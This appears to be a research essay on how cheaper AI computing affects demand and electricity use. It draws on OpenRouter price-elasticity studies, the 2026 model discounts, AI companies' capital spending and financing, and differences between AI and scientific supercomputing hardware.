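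Better-balanced hardware has a similar effect. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity for running agents, which depends partly on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

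### How strongly do customers respond to price?

The most direct evidence on the middle of this sequence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) supplements OpenRouter's daily prices and token counts with company-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Comparing expensive models with cheap ones would give a misleading elasticity, because expensive models are usually better. Demirer and colleagues avoided this by using models that anyone can download and run, since several companies may sell access to the same model at different prices. They used 32,539 observations, each covering one provider, one model and one day, to estimate how token use varied with price after allowing for speed, delay and the length of text the model accepts.

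Adjusting only for the date gave an elasticity of 0.55. Adding a separate adjustment for each model raised it to 1.08. The preferred version, which also allowed for lasting differences between providers and daily changes in each model's popularity, gave 1.11. Its standard error of 0.22 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5, so this estimate alone can't show whether the true value is above or below one.

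Demirer and colleagues nevertheless read the elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against backfire in the short run. They argue that when a provider cuts its price, some of its new sales come from customers switching from other providers of the same model, which doesn't add to total use. The elasticity for the whole market should therefore be smaller than 1.11, and probably below one.

The reasoning is sound, but the estimate is a shaky upper limit. Customers should be very sensitive to price when several companies sell the same model, so 1.11 is surprisingly low. A provider with more customers than it can handle may keep its price high, which would make customers look less sensitive than they are. OpenRouter's software, however, often chooses the provider itself, partly on price, which makes them look more sensitive. The preferred version of the estimate also adjusts for each model's popularity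 on each day, which removes any growth in the model's total use. It therefore measures how customers divide their tokens among sellers and can't directly show whether cheaper AI leads to more AI use.

In the 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis leave the elasticity out of the abstract but keep the finding that the price of a given level of capability fell about a thousandfold.

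A second estimate from OpenRouter data supports the same conclusion. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, grouped 53 models into 20 products by company and price class and followed them for 27 weeks from August 2025. The average product elasticity was 0.78, but it rose to 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter, which nobody can observe directly.

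In Lisk's model, demand is also less elastic for the whole platform than for a single product. The model assumes that OpenRouter has half of the potential market. With the fitted price coefficient of 0.211, a 1 percent fall in every price on the platform would raise total tokens by 0.211 × 0.5, or about 0.1 percent. This figure isn't a measurement, because it depends on the assumed market share, but it supports the view that most of what a product gains from a price cut comes from other products.

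Over the same 27 weeks, weekly tokens on OpenRouter tripled, from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion, while the posted prices of individual models hardly moved. Price cuts on existing models therefore can't explain the growth. New models, new customers and new uses must account for nearly all of it, and neither estimate provides much information about them.

### The discounts of July and August 2026

In 2026, OpenRouter customers got a much larger price cut than the ones in those datasets. OpenRouter sold Luna and Terra at half price from July 27 to August 14. OpenAI cut its own prices three days after the discount began, which brought the total reduction to 90 percent for Luna and 60 percent for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily token use during the discount with the 19 days before it. Luna's use rose 13.8 times and Terra's 5.6 times. Use of Sol, which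 had no discount, rose 1.11 times.

If elasticity is constant, it equals the logarithm of the factor by which tokens rose divided by the logarithm of the factor by which price fell. For Luna, that is ln 13.8 ÷ ln 10.

| Model | New price ÷ old price | New tokens ÷ old tokens | Implied elasticity | Implied elasticity relative to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.10 | 13.8 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Terra | 0.40 | 5.6 | 1.88 | 1.77 |

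The last column divides each model's growth by Sol's to remove changes that affected all three. These figures slightly understate the response because they assume the full discount applied throughout the program. Both models were only 50 percent off for the first three days, and accounting for this raises the elasticities in the fourth column to about 1.20 and 1.94.

All these values are above one. At the deeper discounts, customers would have spent 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and 2.2 times as much on Terra. Someone looking only at these two models could conclude that cheaper AI causes backfire.

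But the two models started with just 0.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, and much of their gain probably came from other models. Their combined share rose to 7.8 percent, while models from rival companies lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain in share came from rivals. A customer who switches from a rival's model to Luna isn't necessarily using more AI.

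Because shares always add up to 100 percent, the other models' shares would have fallen even if every extra Luna token had been for a new use. New uses would also raise the total number of tokens, which can be roughly estimated from OpenRouter's figures. OpenAI's share of all tokens rose from 7.1 to 12.4 percent while its volume nearly doubled. If its volume had exactly doubled, the total would have grown to 2 × 7.1 ÷ 12.4, or about 1.15, times its earlier level, so actual growth was somewhat below 15 percent. At the pace Lisk recorded the previous winter, the platform would have grown about 12 percent over the same interval anyway. On these figures, the discounts mostly moved tokens from one model to another and added little to the total.

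Some of the added tokens may also have been existing usage that moved to OpenRouter. The half-price offer applied to purchases through OpenRouter, so a developer who normally bought directly from OpenAI could save money by switching. That would raise OpenRouter's token count without changing the load on OpenAI's chips.

The models were also new, so their use might have grown without the discounts. All three became generally available on July 9, a day after the comparison period began, and use of a new model often grows for weeks as developers test it and build it into their products. Sol launched the same day and its use grew little, which suggests that the discounts mattered. Still, developers may try a company's best model immediately and take longer to move routine work to the smaller ones.

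Usage after August 14 shows how unreliable the comparison is. When the half-price offer ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their average daily tokens over the next six days were 1.38 times as high as during the program. OpenRouter attributes the rise mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only 32 percent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used the models during the program used them at all in those six days. A few companies launching a new product can evidently increase total usage by more than a doubling of the price reduces it.

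### Better models, new uses and longer tasks

A developer may need months to build a product around a cheaper model, and a company may need longer to reorganize its work around that product. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their short-run result does not rule out backfire over longer periods, and they consider the rapid growth in tokens consistent with backfire.

Over those longer periods, the price of AI has fallen very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, answering a question from a doctoral-level science test with 75 percent accuracy cost 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. The cost falls 75-fold a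 year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

The rate of decline varies with the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3-fold and 24-fold a year on two mathematics tests, and others that range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. OpenAI's own comparison puts Luna's cost per task at about 6 percent of what similar performance cost a year earlier. That 17-fold fall is close to Roodman and Bye's average.

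Better chips account for only a small part of the fall in AI prices. The hardware cost of computing speed in leading AI clusters fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, other changes must have cut prices nearly tenfold a year, chiefly smaller models that do the same work, better software and lower profit margins. New hardware that made AI ten times cheaper would be a remarkable advance in chip design, but it would cut customers' prices by only as much as they usually fall in about eleven months.

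The industry's computing capacity grew throughout these price falls. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Efficiency gains much larger than those in the supercomputer record therefore didn't reduce AI's total computing. It is harder to tell whether they increased it, because AI models also gained abilities that were not available earlier at any price.

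Efficiency gains didn't reduce use partly because customers moved to better models. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of GPT-4's level of capability fell a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price OpenRouter customers paid stayed roughly constant during 2025, at about $1 per million tokens read and $2 to $4 per million written. Many customers bought the year's best models instead of cheap ones that matched the previous year's best. Estimates of how many more tokens people buy when prices fall don't capture this shift to more expensive tokens, which often need more computing.

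In late 2025, translation users paid an average of 17 cents per million tokens read and chose much less capable models than programmers did. Once a cheap model translates well enough, they gain little from a better one. Efficiency gains in such uses are more likely to reduce the amount of computing used, unless lower prices lead people to translate far more text.

Cheaper models sometimes bring in new work. Demirer and colleagues tracked token use on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use rose almost exactly as much as its predecessor's fell. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, appeared to take few tokens from other models, and total use grew along with it. This is probably the best evidence from OpenRouter that low prices bring new uses, but it is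 only a before-and-after comparison, and most of the launches they marked made no visible difference to the platform's total.

Agents may add more to demand than new customers, because a single user can set one to work for hours. Quilici and colleagues report that agent work has grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominates traffic on commercial AI systems. In an extreme case, Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Price cuts alone could not plausibly produce that growth. The agents also became good enough to trust with longer tasks, and lower prices made it affordable to let them run.

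Chips may eventually be able to run more agents than there is work for. Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing hardware produced over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones. Those agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now.

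People also have to give the agents tasks and check the results, which limits how much demand responds to cheaper tokens. A reader of Roodman and Bye objected that the price of finished work includes failed attempts and human review, and so must fall more slowly than the price of reaching a test score. Suppose tokens make up 20 percent of the cost of finished work and human review the rest. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the work becomes only 18 percent cheaper. Even if demand for the work has an elasticity of 3, customers buy 1.8 times as much of it. If each token also needs a tenth of the electricity, power use falls by 82 percent. Demand would respond much more strongly if agents took over the checking, because tokens would then be most of the cost.

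### A model of electricity use to 2050

Because no one has observed the long-run elasticity, some researchers assume a range of values and model the results. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI computing to GCAM, an established model of energy, the economy and climate, and runs it for the United States. In the baseline, AI data centers use about 420 terawatt-hours in 2030 and 830 in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity.

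When the researchers varied the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2, with 0.7 as the baseline, electricity use changed by no more than 5 percent. They also varied the income elasticity, which is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by one percent. Lowering it from 2.5 to 1.6 cut mid-century electricity use by 56 percent, and raising it to 3.5 increased it by 146 percent. They conclude that economic growth matters far more than price.

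The price elasticity can matter much more when chips improve than these tests suggest. The tests hold the energy per operation fixed, so they contain no efficiency gain for customers to respond to. The price of AI computing probably changes little in them, and an elasticity has an effect only when a price changes. If the cost fell tenfold, power use would be multiplied by 10^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. Over the same range of elasticities, the result would run from an 84 percent fall at 0.2 to a 58 percent rise at 1.2.

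The model includes scenarios with improving hardware. In the faster one, computing performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and electricity use falls so low that the researchers call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test. Demand growth outweighs efficiency gains in that scenario only at very high income elasticities.

That result depends on how slowly demand grows in the model. Energy per operation is constant in the baseline, so the rise from 420 to 830 terawatt-hours means AI computing only doubles between 2030 and 2050. Emberson estimates that it has recently doubled every seven months.

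## What changes when investors rather than legislatures pay?

An AI company has to pay for a data center before it can sell anything that runs there, so its budget depends partly on how much investors expect to earn later. A national laboratory gets its money from a government, which takes longer.

### How a government buys a supercomputer

A government supercomputer purchase starts with a mission. El Capitan was meant to run 3D simulations for the nuclear weapons program so detailed that existing computers could barely run them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). Congress appropriates money for such projects year by year, and the department invites bids. It chose Cray over rivals in the CORAL-2 procurement, although IBM had built the laboratory's previous machine, Sierra, as The Next Platform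 reported.

The $600 million contract for El Capitan promised more than 1.5 exaflops. The Exascale Computing Project's *Cray Wins NNSA–Livermore ‘El Capitan’ Exascale Contract* gives the original timetable, with delivery in late 2022 and full production a year later. El Capitan didn't top the TOP500 until 2024, but it now reaches 1.8 exaflops. If the price stayed the same, the laboratory got a faster machine than it was promised instead of spending less.

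A separate project prepared the building for the computer. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The road to El Capitan* reports that this project finished in 2022, within its $100 million budget. The laboratory therefore had much of the power and cooling supply in place before the computer arrived.

The laboratory then runs the machine until it can afford a successor. Oak Ridge gets a new main machine about every five years. Titan dates from 2012, Summit from 2018 and Frontier from 2022, and Discovery is due in 2028. If a better chip appears just after a purchase, the laboratory may have to wait most of that time before it can buy a machine that uses it.

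### How constant were the budgets?

The table below gives American supercomputer prices in 2025 dollars, with contract prices adjusted using the consumer price index. *Cray Gets $174 Million U.S. Supercomputer Contract* (Burt, 2014) reports the price of Trinity, a nuclear weapons machine at Los Alamos, and Oak Ridge Today reports Frontier's. Summit's figure is the hardware cost from Pilz and colleagues, which was already in 2025 dollars.

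| Machine | Contract year | Price at the time | Price in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | 2014 | $174 million | $237 million |
| Summit | – | – | $200 million |
| Frontier | 2019 | $600 million | $755 million |
| El Capitan | 2019 | $600 million | $755 million |
| Discovery and Lux together | 2025 | over $1 billion | over $1 billion |

These budgets grew. Of the two weapons machines, El Capitan was contracted five years after Trinity and cost more than three times as much. That comparison probably exaggerates the trend, because El Capitan led the world ranking and Trinity never did. But Summit also led the ranking, and Frontier, its successor at Oak Ridge, cost three to four times as much. I give a range because sources differ on Frontier's price. Pilz and colleagues put its hardware at $600 million in 2025 dollars, a fifth below the inflation-adjusted contract price, perhaps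 because the contract covered more than hardware.

The next price increase looks much smaller. Discovery and Lux, two new machines at Oak Ridge, together cost about a third more than Frontier, and part of that money is private. In the government record, prices jumped when the United States decided to build exascale machines and have risen slowly since. A forecast that assumed constant spending would have missed that jump. If hardware cost per watt stays the same, a jump in price raises power draw by the same factor.

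### Where AI companies get the money

AI companies' budgets have grown faster, from a far higher base. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists companies' plans for 2026 capital spending, which covers buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $88 billion. Not all of this is for AI. The first four companies' total is nearly three times what it was two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

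Until recently these companies could pay for most of their data centers with cash from their other businesses, but Alphabet, Google's parent, no longer can. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash and it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That spending equals El Capitan's inflation-adjusted price about every 32 hours.

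The difference between those two sums, called free cash flow, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet covered the shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, together over four times what it needed that quarter. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company had already announced $84.8 billion in share sales in June. *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Alphabet's long-term debt rose about 479 percent in a year.

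Alphabet's negative free cash flow overstates how far its AI spending has exceeded the cash its business generates. Rijo calculates that changes in inventory, unpaid bills and similar items lowered free cash flow by $21.2 billion compared with the same quarter of 2025. Without that swing, it would have been about $12 billion, still only half of what it was a year earlier. Some of the inventory may be AI chips that Alphabet intends to sell to others.

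Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.12 billion in the same quarter, and the company disclosed in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises*, 2026). Meta is in no immediate danger, because it holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, 2026) and is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening its founder's control.

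Companies can also get a data center without buying one. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future payments, including $1.3 trillion for leases that haven't started and $1.9 trillion for other orders. The total includes some things unrelated to AI, such as Alphabet's and Amazon's payments for content, and leaves out existing leases and debt. Oracle plans to pay less at the start of a project by borrowing from its suppliers and taking payments from customers in advance (IT之家, *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*, 2026).

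The leases matter for the physical footprint because some run for 30 years, several times the useful life of a chip. A company that signs one must keep paying for the building after it has replaced the chips inside, perhaps more than once. If a much more efficient chip arrives in 2030, the company can leave part of the building empty, sublet it or fill it with new hardware. It owes the same rent in each case, so adding hardware there costs less than adding it at a new site. Long leases therefore encourage companies to increase computing capacity rather than shrink their sites, at least while they have enough money for the chips.

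### Budgets that depend on forecasts

An investor will pay for a data center if the cash it is likely to earn, after running costs, is worth more than the price. Cash that arrives later counts for less, because the investor could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. With a required return r, the most that an investor should pay is:

affordable budget = sum over all years t of (expected cash in year t ÷ (1 + r)^t)

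Suppose a company expects its new chips to earn $1 billion in their first year and last five years, and its investors want a 10 percent return. The amount it can afford to spend then depends on how fast it expects those earnings to grow.

| Expected growth in earnings per year | Affordable budget |
|---|---|
| None | $3.8 billion |
| 20 percent | $5.5 billion |
| 50 percent | $9.3 billion |
| 100 percent | $21.0 billion |

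First-year earnings are the same in every row. If investors lower their growth forecast from 100 to 50 percent, the affordable budget falls by more than half, even if the company has lost no customers. The budget also falls if investors require a higher return. At 50 percent growth, investors who require a 20 percent return instead of 10 percent would pay only $6.8 billion.

Alphabet's commitments have grown too fast for current sales to explain. Stanciuc reports that they passed $1 trillion in October 2026, nearly eight times the amount a year earlier. Over the same year, Alphabet's revenue rose 25 percent, and revenue from Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing, doubled. Present demand still matters because strong cloud sales make a high forecast more believable.

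An AI company's response to better hardware depends on how the hardware changes investors' forecasts. If investors think cheaper computing will open up large new markets, they may provide more money, which would raise total spending on computing. If they think it will mostly push prices down, they may provide less. A laboratory with a fixed appropriation would spend the same amount either way. The government record is therefore a poor guide to the size of an AI company's response, and possibly to its direction.

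### The share falls of autumn 2026

Investors became more cautious in October 2026. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it reported results, even though revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations. Alphabet's fell more than 11 percent in after-hours trading on October 28, erasing over $280 billion of market value. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 2.9 percent, its worst day since June.

AI spending wasn't the only cause. Alphabet's search business had slowed, and a poor forecast from Intel contributed to the fall on October 30. The analyst Lango, whom Gerut quotes, considered demand for AI healthy and called Alphabet's trouble a "how do we pay for it" problem.

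Smaller companies had a harder time. CoreWeave, one of the young companies called "neoclouds" that rent out AI chips, lost 23.6 percent of its share value in one week, and some of the sector's bonds traded at prices that imply a serious risk of default. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation into these problems. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell about 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). A few large deals can swing monthly totals, but a fall this large is hard to explain that way alone.

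The investigation cites a count of at least 47 large American data center projects delayed, withdrawn or refused by authorities during 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimate that $64 billion in planned investment was halted in the third quarter. These totals don't measure the effect of finance alone, because problems with electricity and permits also stopped projects. Lack of money more clearly threatens a $45 billion contract between Anthropic and the British company Nscale, which Anthropic may be able to cancel if Nscale can't finance its site in West Virginia or finishes late.

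The largest companies barely changed their plans. Alphabet confirmed its 2026 spending forecast and expects to spend $300 billion in 2027. Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 range but declined to give a figure for 2027. Microsoft lowered its annual forecast by $5 billion because neoclouds were late in delivering capacity, according to the Russian site ServerNews (*У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД*, 2026).

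Analysts expect the same divide to continue. 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that neoclouds will spend $755 billion from 2027 to 2030, about 40 percent less than the firm's earlier forecast. Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecast for Microsoft by 11 percent and for Amazon by only 2 percent. Neocloud spending would still grow, by roughly 40 percent in 2027 and less than 10 percent in 2028.

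These are forecasts, but the pattern makes sense because a company with a profitable older business can keep building when lenders lose interest, while one that depends on loans can't. None of these cutbacks came from a change in hardware. If a new type of chip had gone on sale in summer 2026, an observer could easily have blamed it for a slowdown that the lenders caused.

### What companies did after DeepSeek

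In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors by releasing a capable model that was unusually cheap to build and run. Shares in chip makers fell because the model seemed to show that AI needed fewer chips. Energy companies lost more than $40 billion of market value in one day, according to Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate*.

Economists soon objected that this got the effect backwards. Nouriel Roubini of New York University predicted that cheaper AI would massively increase demand for computing, and analysts at Morgan Stanley also thought the Jevons paradox applied. Within a day of the sell-off, Chevron and GE Vernova announced plans to build power plants for data centers, with enough capacity to supply 3 million homes. The companies must have made these plans well before the DeepSeek news, but they didn't withdraw them.

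Alphabet's later spending fits Roubini's prediction. Rijo lists the company's capital spending for five quarters and each quarter's growth over the year before, so the earlier figures can be calculated. Spending was about $14.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024, just before the DeepSeek episode, and $17.2 billion in the quarter when it happened. It then rose every quarter, reaching $51.4 billion in late 2026, 3.6 times the level before DeepSeek.

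This is good evidence against the idea that a cheaper model would make large companies build less, but much weaker evidence that it made them build more. Alphabet might have spent just as much if DeepSeek had never released anything, because models became more capable over those two years, agents came into wide use, and companies may have feared falling behind their rivals.

The episode is also an imperfect guide to what a new chip would do. DeepSeek's savings came largely from better software and model design, which other companies could copy to make the chips they already owned more productive. A new type of chip would compete with those chips.

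The companies' finances have also weakened since then. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet still generated twice as much cash from operations as it spent on property and equipment, so it could ignore a bad week in the stock market. A year later, four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total had negative free cash flow. If another efficiency surprise made investors doubt that AI needs so many data centers, those four would find it harder to keep spending as before.

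### When a new chip makes old ones less valuable

A new chip can reduce the value of hardware that companies have already bought, by an amount that depends mainly on the new chip's price.

Suppose a unit of computing costs 100 to produce on today's hardware, including 7 for electricity, as in Epoch AI's model. If new chips are plentiful and suppliers compete, the market price falls to the cost of producing a unit on the new hardware. Owners of old chips have to accept that price but still pay 7 per unit for electricity.

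| New hardware | Market price of computing | Old hardware's income after electricity | Change in that income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 93 | – |
| Uses a tenth of the electricity, costs the same to buy | 93.7 | 86.7 | −7% |
| Halves the whole cost | 50 | 43 | −54% |
| Cuts the whole cost tenfold | 10 | 3 | −97% |

A new chip that saves only electricity hardly harms the owners of existing hardware, but one that halves the total cost of computing takes away more than half of the income they need to pay for that hardware. They would lose this income gradually, because factories need years to make enough new chips to set the market price, and a shortage of computing keeps the rent on old chips high.

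When the whole cost halves, the old chips still earn much more than their electricity costs, so their owners have good reason to keep them running. At first, the new chips add to total power draw instead of replacing the old ones. Only the tenfold cut brings the old chips close to being switched off, because 3 may not cover staff and repairs. Owners would also retire old chips earlier at sites with no spare electricity, where each one uses power that a better chip could use.

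Debt makes the loss more serious. *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that neoclouds have begun to borrow short-term and against their hardware. Nebius, for example, took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for better conditions in the bond market. If a company borrowed 70 percent of the value of its chips and a competing chip then halved that value, the company would owe more than the chips were worth and might be unable to renew its loan.

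A lender that seized the chips would probably keep them running, or sell them to someone who would, for the same reason their owner ran them. The damage would fall mostly on the next round of construction, since lenders who had just lost money on chips would be reluctant to finance more. It could also spread to suppliers. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about how many indebted neoclouds the market and Nvidia can support.

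At larger companies, the loss would appear in the accounts. *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* (Lair, 2026) explains that most of their AI spending has yet to reduce their profits, because they spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter of 2026, about a sixth of its capital spending. If a new chip shortened the useful life of the old ones, companies would have to deduct the remaining cost from their profits sooner.

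A credible announcement of a far cheaper chip might cause a pause in data center construction, even if the chip later leads to more of it. In Epoch AI's model, servers that last only three years raise a data center's yearly cost by about half. An investor who expects the new chip to make them obsolete that quickly will demand much higher revenue before paying for the site.

Government laboratories are largely protected from financial losses when better chips arrive. El Capitan doesn't have to earn rent or serve as collateral for a loan, so a better chip doesn't cause a loss that reduces the next budget. The long government record contains no example of a hardware breakthrough that bankrupted its own buyers, which limits its value as a guide to AI.

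### Machines with public and private money

The two kinds of funding are becoming less distinct. In October 2025 the US government announced two supercomputers for Oak Ridge, both with AMD chips but with different funding arrangements. Discovery uses traditional procurement. Lux uses a new model in which the government and companies invest together and can share the computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) describes Lux as led by AMD and based partly on Oracle's cloud infrastructure.

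The department expects the new model to shorten the wait for a machine from years to months. Lux was due in early 2026, and *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that it entered the TOP500 at number 14 that November. Discovery won't arrive until 2028. The difference comes from hardware as well as money. Lux uses chips that AMD already sold, while Discovery will use a later generation and should be far faster than Frontier.

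AMD (2025) describes the $1 billion for the two machines as a combination of public and private funding. The total doesn't show how much came from each side, so it is hard to tell how much AMD's money determined the size of Lux. But a chip maker has commercial reasons to invest in such a machine, and its ability to invest depends on the same investors who pay for AI data centers. If more laboratories buy computers this way, a fall in AI share prices could delay government machines too, and the top of the TOP500 would no longer reflect public budgets alone.

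## Does new hardware help AI and scientific computing equally?

Discovery, the Oak Ridge machine due in 2028, will both train AI models and advance scientific computing, according to AMD, which makes its chips. These two kinds of work need different things from hardware, so a new chip can help one a lot and the other only a little.

A simulation of weather or a nuclear explosion usually moves forward in many short steps that each add small changes to large numbers. With 16 bits instead of 64, the computer keeps only about three digits of each number. In the usual 16-bit format, neighboring values near 10 are 0.0078 apart. If a simulation adds 0.001 degrees to a temperature of 10 degrees at every step, the sum rounds back to 10 each time. After a thousand steps, the temperature is still 10 degrees when it should be 11.

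Neural networks tolerate rounding errors better than scientific computing does. Each output depends on sums of thousands of products, so many of the errors cancel out. A language model also mostly needs to rank good next words above bad ones. Developers still keep some quantities, such as running totals, at higher precision.

### Arithmetic and memory

Many simulations also need fast memory more than fast arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes 137 billion operations on about 50 million numbers. At 64 bits per number, that is 341 operations for each byte of data, if each number moves only once. Matsuoka (2026) notes in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* that a simulation that updates each point in space from its six neighbors does only about half an operation per byte. Unless the memory is very fast, the processor's arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting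 for data in such a simulation.

Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication, but few scientific programs do. In *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) ran 47 configurations of eleven scientific programs and benchmarks on an AMD chip. Memory speed limited most of them. They estimate that large, dense matrix multiplication dominates less than 10 percent of scientific computing.

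Suppose a new device makes matrix multiplication ten times as energy-efficient and changes nothing else. An AI company that uses 90 percent of its computing energy for matrix multiplication would need 81 percent less energy to do the same work, while a laboratory that uses 10 percent for it would need only 9 percent less.

Memory speed can also limit AI. A model writes text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. For one user, a chip using 8-bit weights does about two operations per byte it reads. Nvidia's B300 chip can do 5 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic but read only 8 terabytes per second, so it needs 625 operations per byte to keep its 8-bit units busy. A company can reach that ratio by serving about 310 users at once, so that the chip uses each weight 310 times after reading it. But the chip also has to read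 stored results for each user's conversation, and serving users together doesn't reduce that traffic. Faster memory therefore helps both AI companies serving users and laboratories running simulations.

### What LineShine's scores measure

The mixed-precision version of Linpack, HPL-MxP, shows how much a machine gains from using shorter numbers. The computer first solves a system of equations mostly in low-precision arithmetic, which gives an approximate answer. It then calculates the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic, solves for a correction, and repeats these steps until the answer is accurate enough.

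*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed-precision run in which Aurora's GPUs did the low-precision work and its CPUs calculated the corrections. Storing the matrix in 16 bits left room for twice as many unknowns as in the Linpack run. Doubling the unknowns takes eight times as many operations, but at the reported speeds the mixed-precision run would last 3.1 hours, compared with 4.4 hours for the Linpack run.

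The table combines June 2026 results from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) and *HPCG* (2026). CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, uses Nvidia's B200 chips. Its mixed-precision speed is calculated from the published ratio.

| Machine | Linpack (exaflops) | Mixed precision (exaflops) | Mixed precision ÷ Linpack | HPCG ÷ Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
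| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 0.442 | – | – | 3.6% |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.3 | 24.4 | 2.8% |

LineShine's ratio of 3.6 is low because of its processor. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives the processor's theoretical 16-bit speed as only four times its 64-bit speed, so the ratio could not be much higher. CHIE-4 is 21st on the TOP500, with 6 percent of LineShine's Linpack speed but 42 percent of its mixed-precision speed.

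LineShine, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, has a theoretical speed of about 11 exaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic used for AI. That is slower than Frontier, a 2022 machine with 14.4 exaflops, and about an eighteenth of Colossus's 198.

HPCG, by contrast, solves equations in which most of the matrix entries are zero, as in many simulations of fluids and structures, so the computer does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. LineShine's HPCG score is 1 percent of its Linpack score, which is typical. Fugaku's ratio is higher because its memory is fast relative to its arithmetic speed.

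Hardware has also improved at a different rate on HPCG than on Linpack. The physicist Huebl calculated in 2018 that Summit achieved 0.30 gigaflops per watt on HPCG. The same calculation gives 0.54 for Fugaku, 0.59 for El Capitan and 0.52 for LineShine. Between Fugaku and El Capitan, efficiency rose fourfold on Linpack but only about 10 percent on HPCG. The HPCG figures all use the power from the Linpack run, which may be higher than a machine draws during HPCG.

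HPCG is a harsh test, and Huebl assumes that most scientific programs fall between it and Linpack. But if a laboratory's programs depend mainly on memory, the laboratory has had much smaller efficiency gains in recent years than the TOP500 suggests. It may have needed a large new machine to get even a moderate increase in useful speed. That would help explain why the power draw of government machines didn't fall, even if buyers had no large savings to spend.

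### Chips designed for AI

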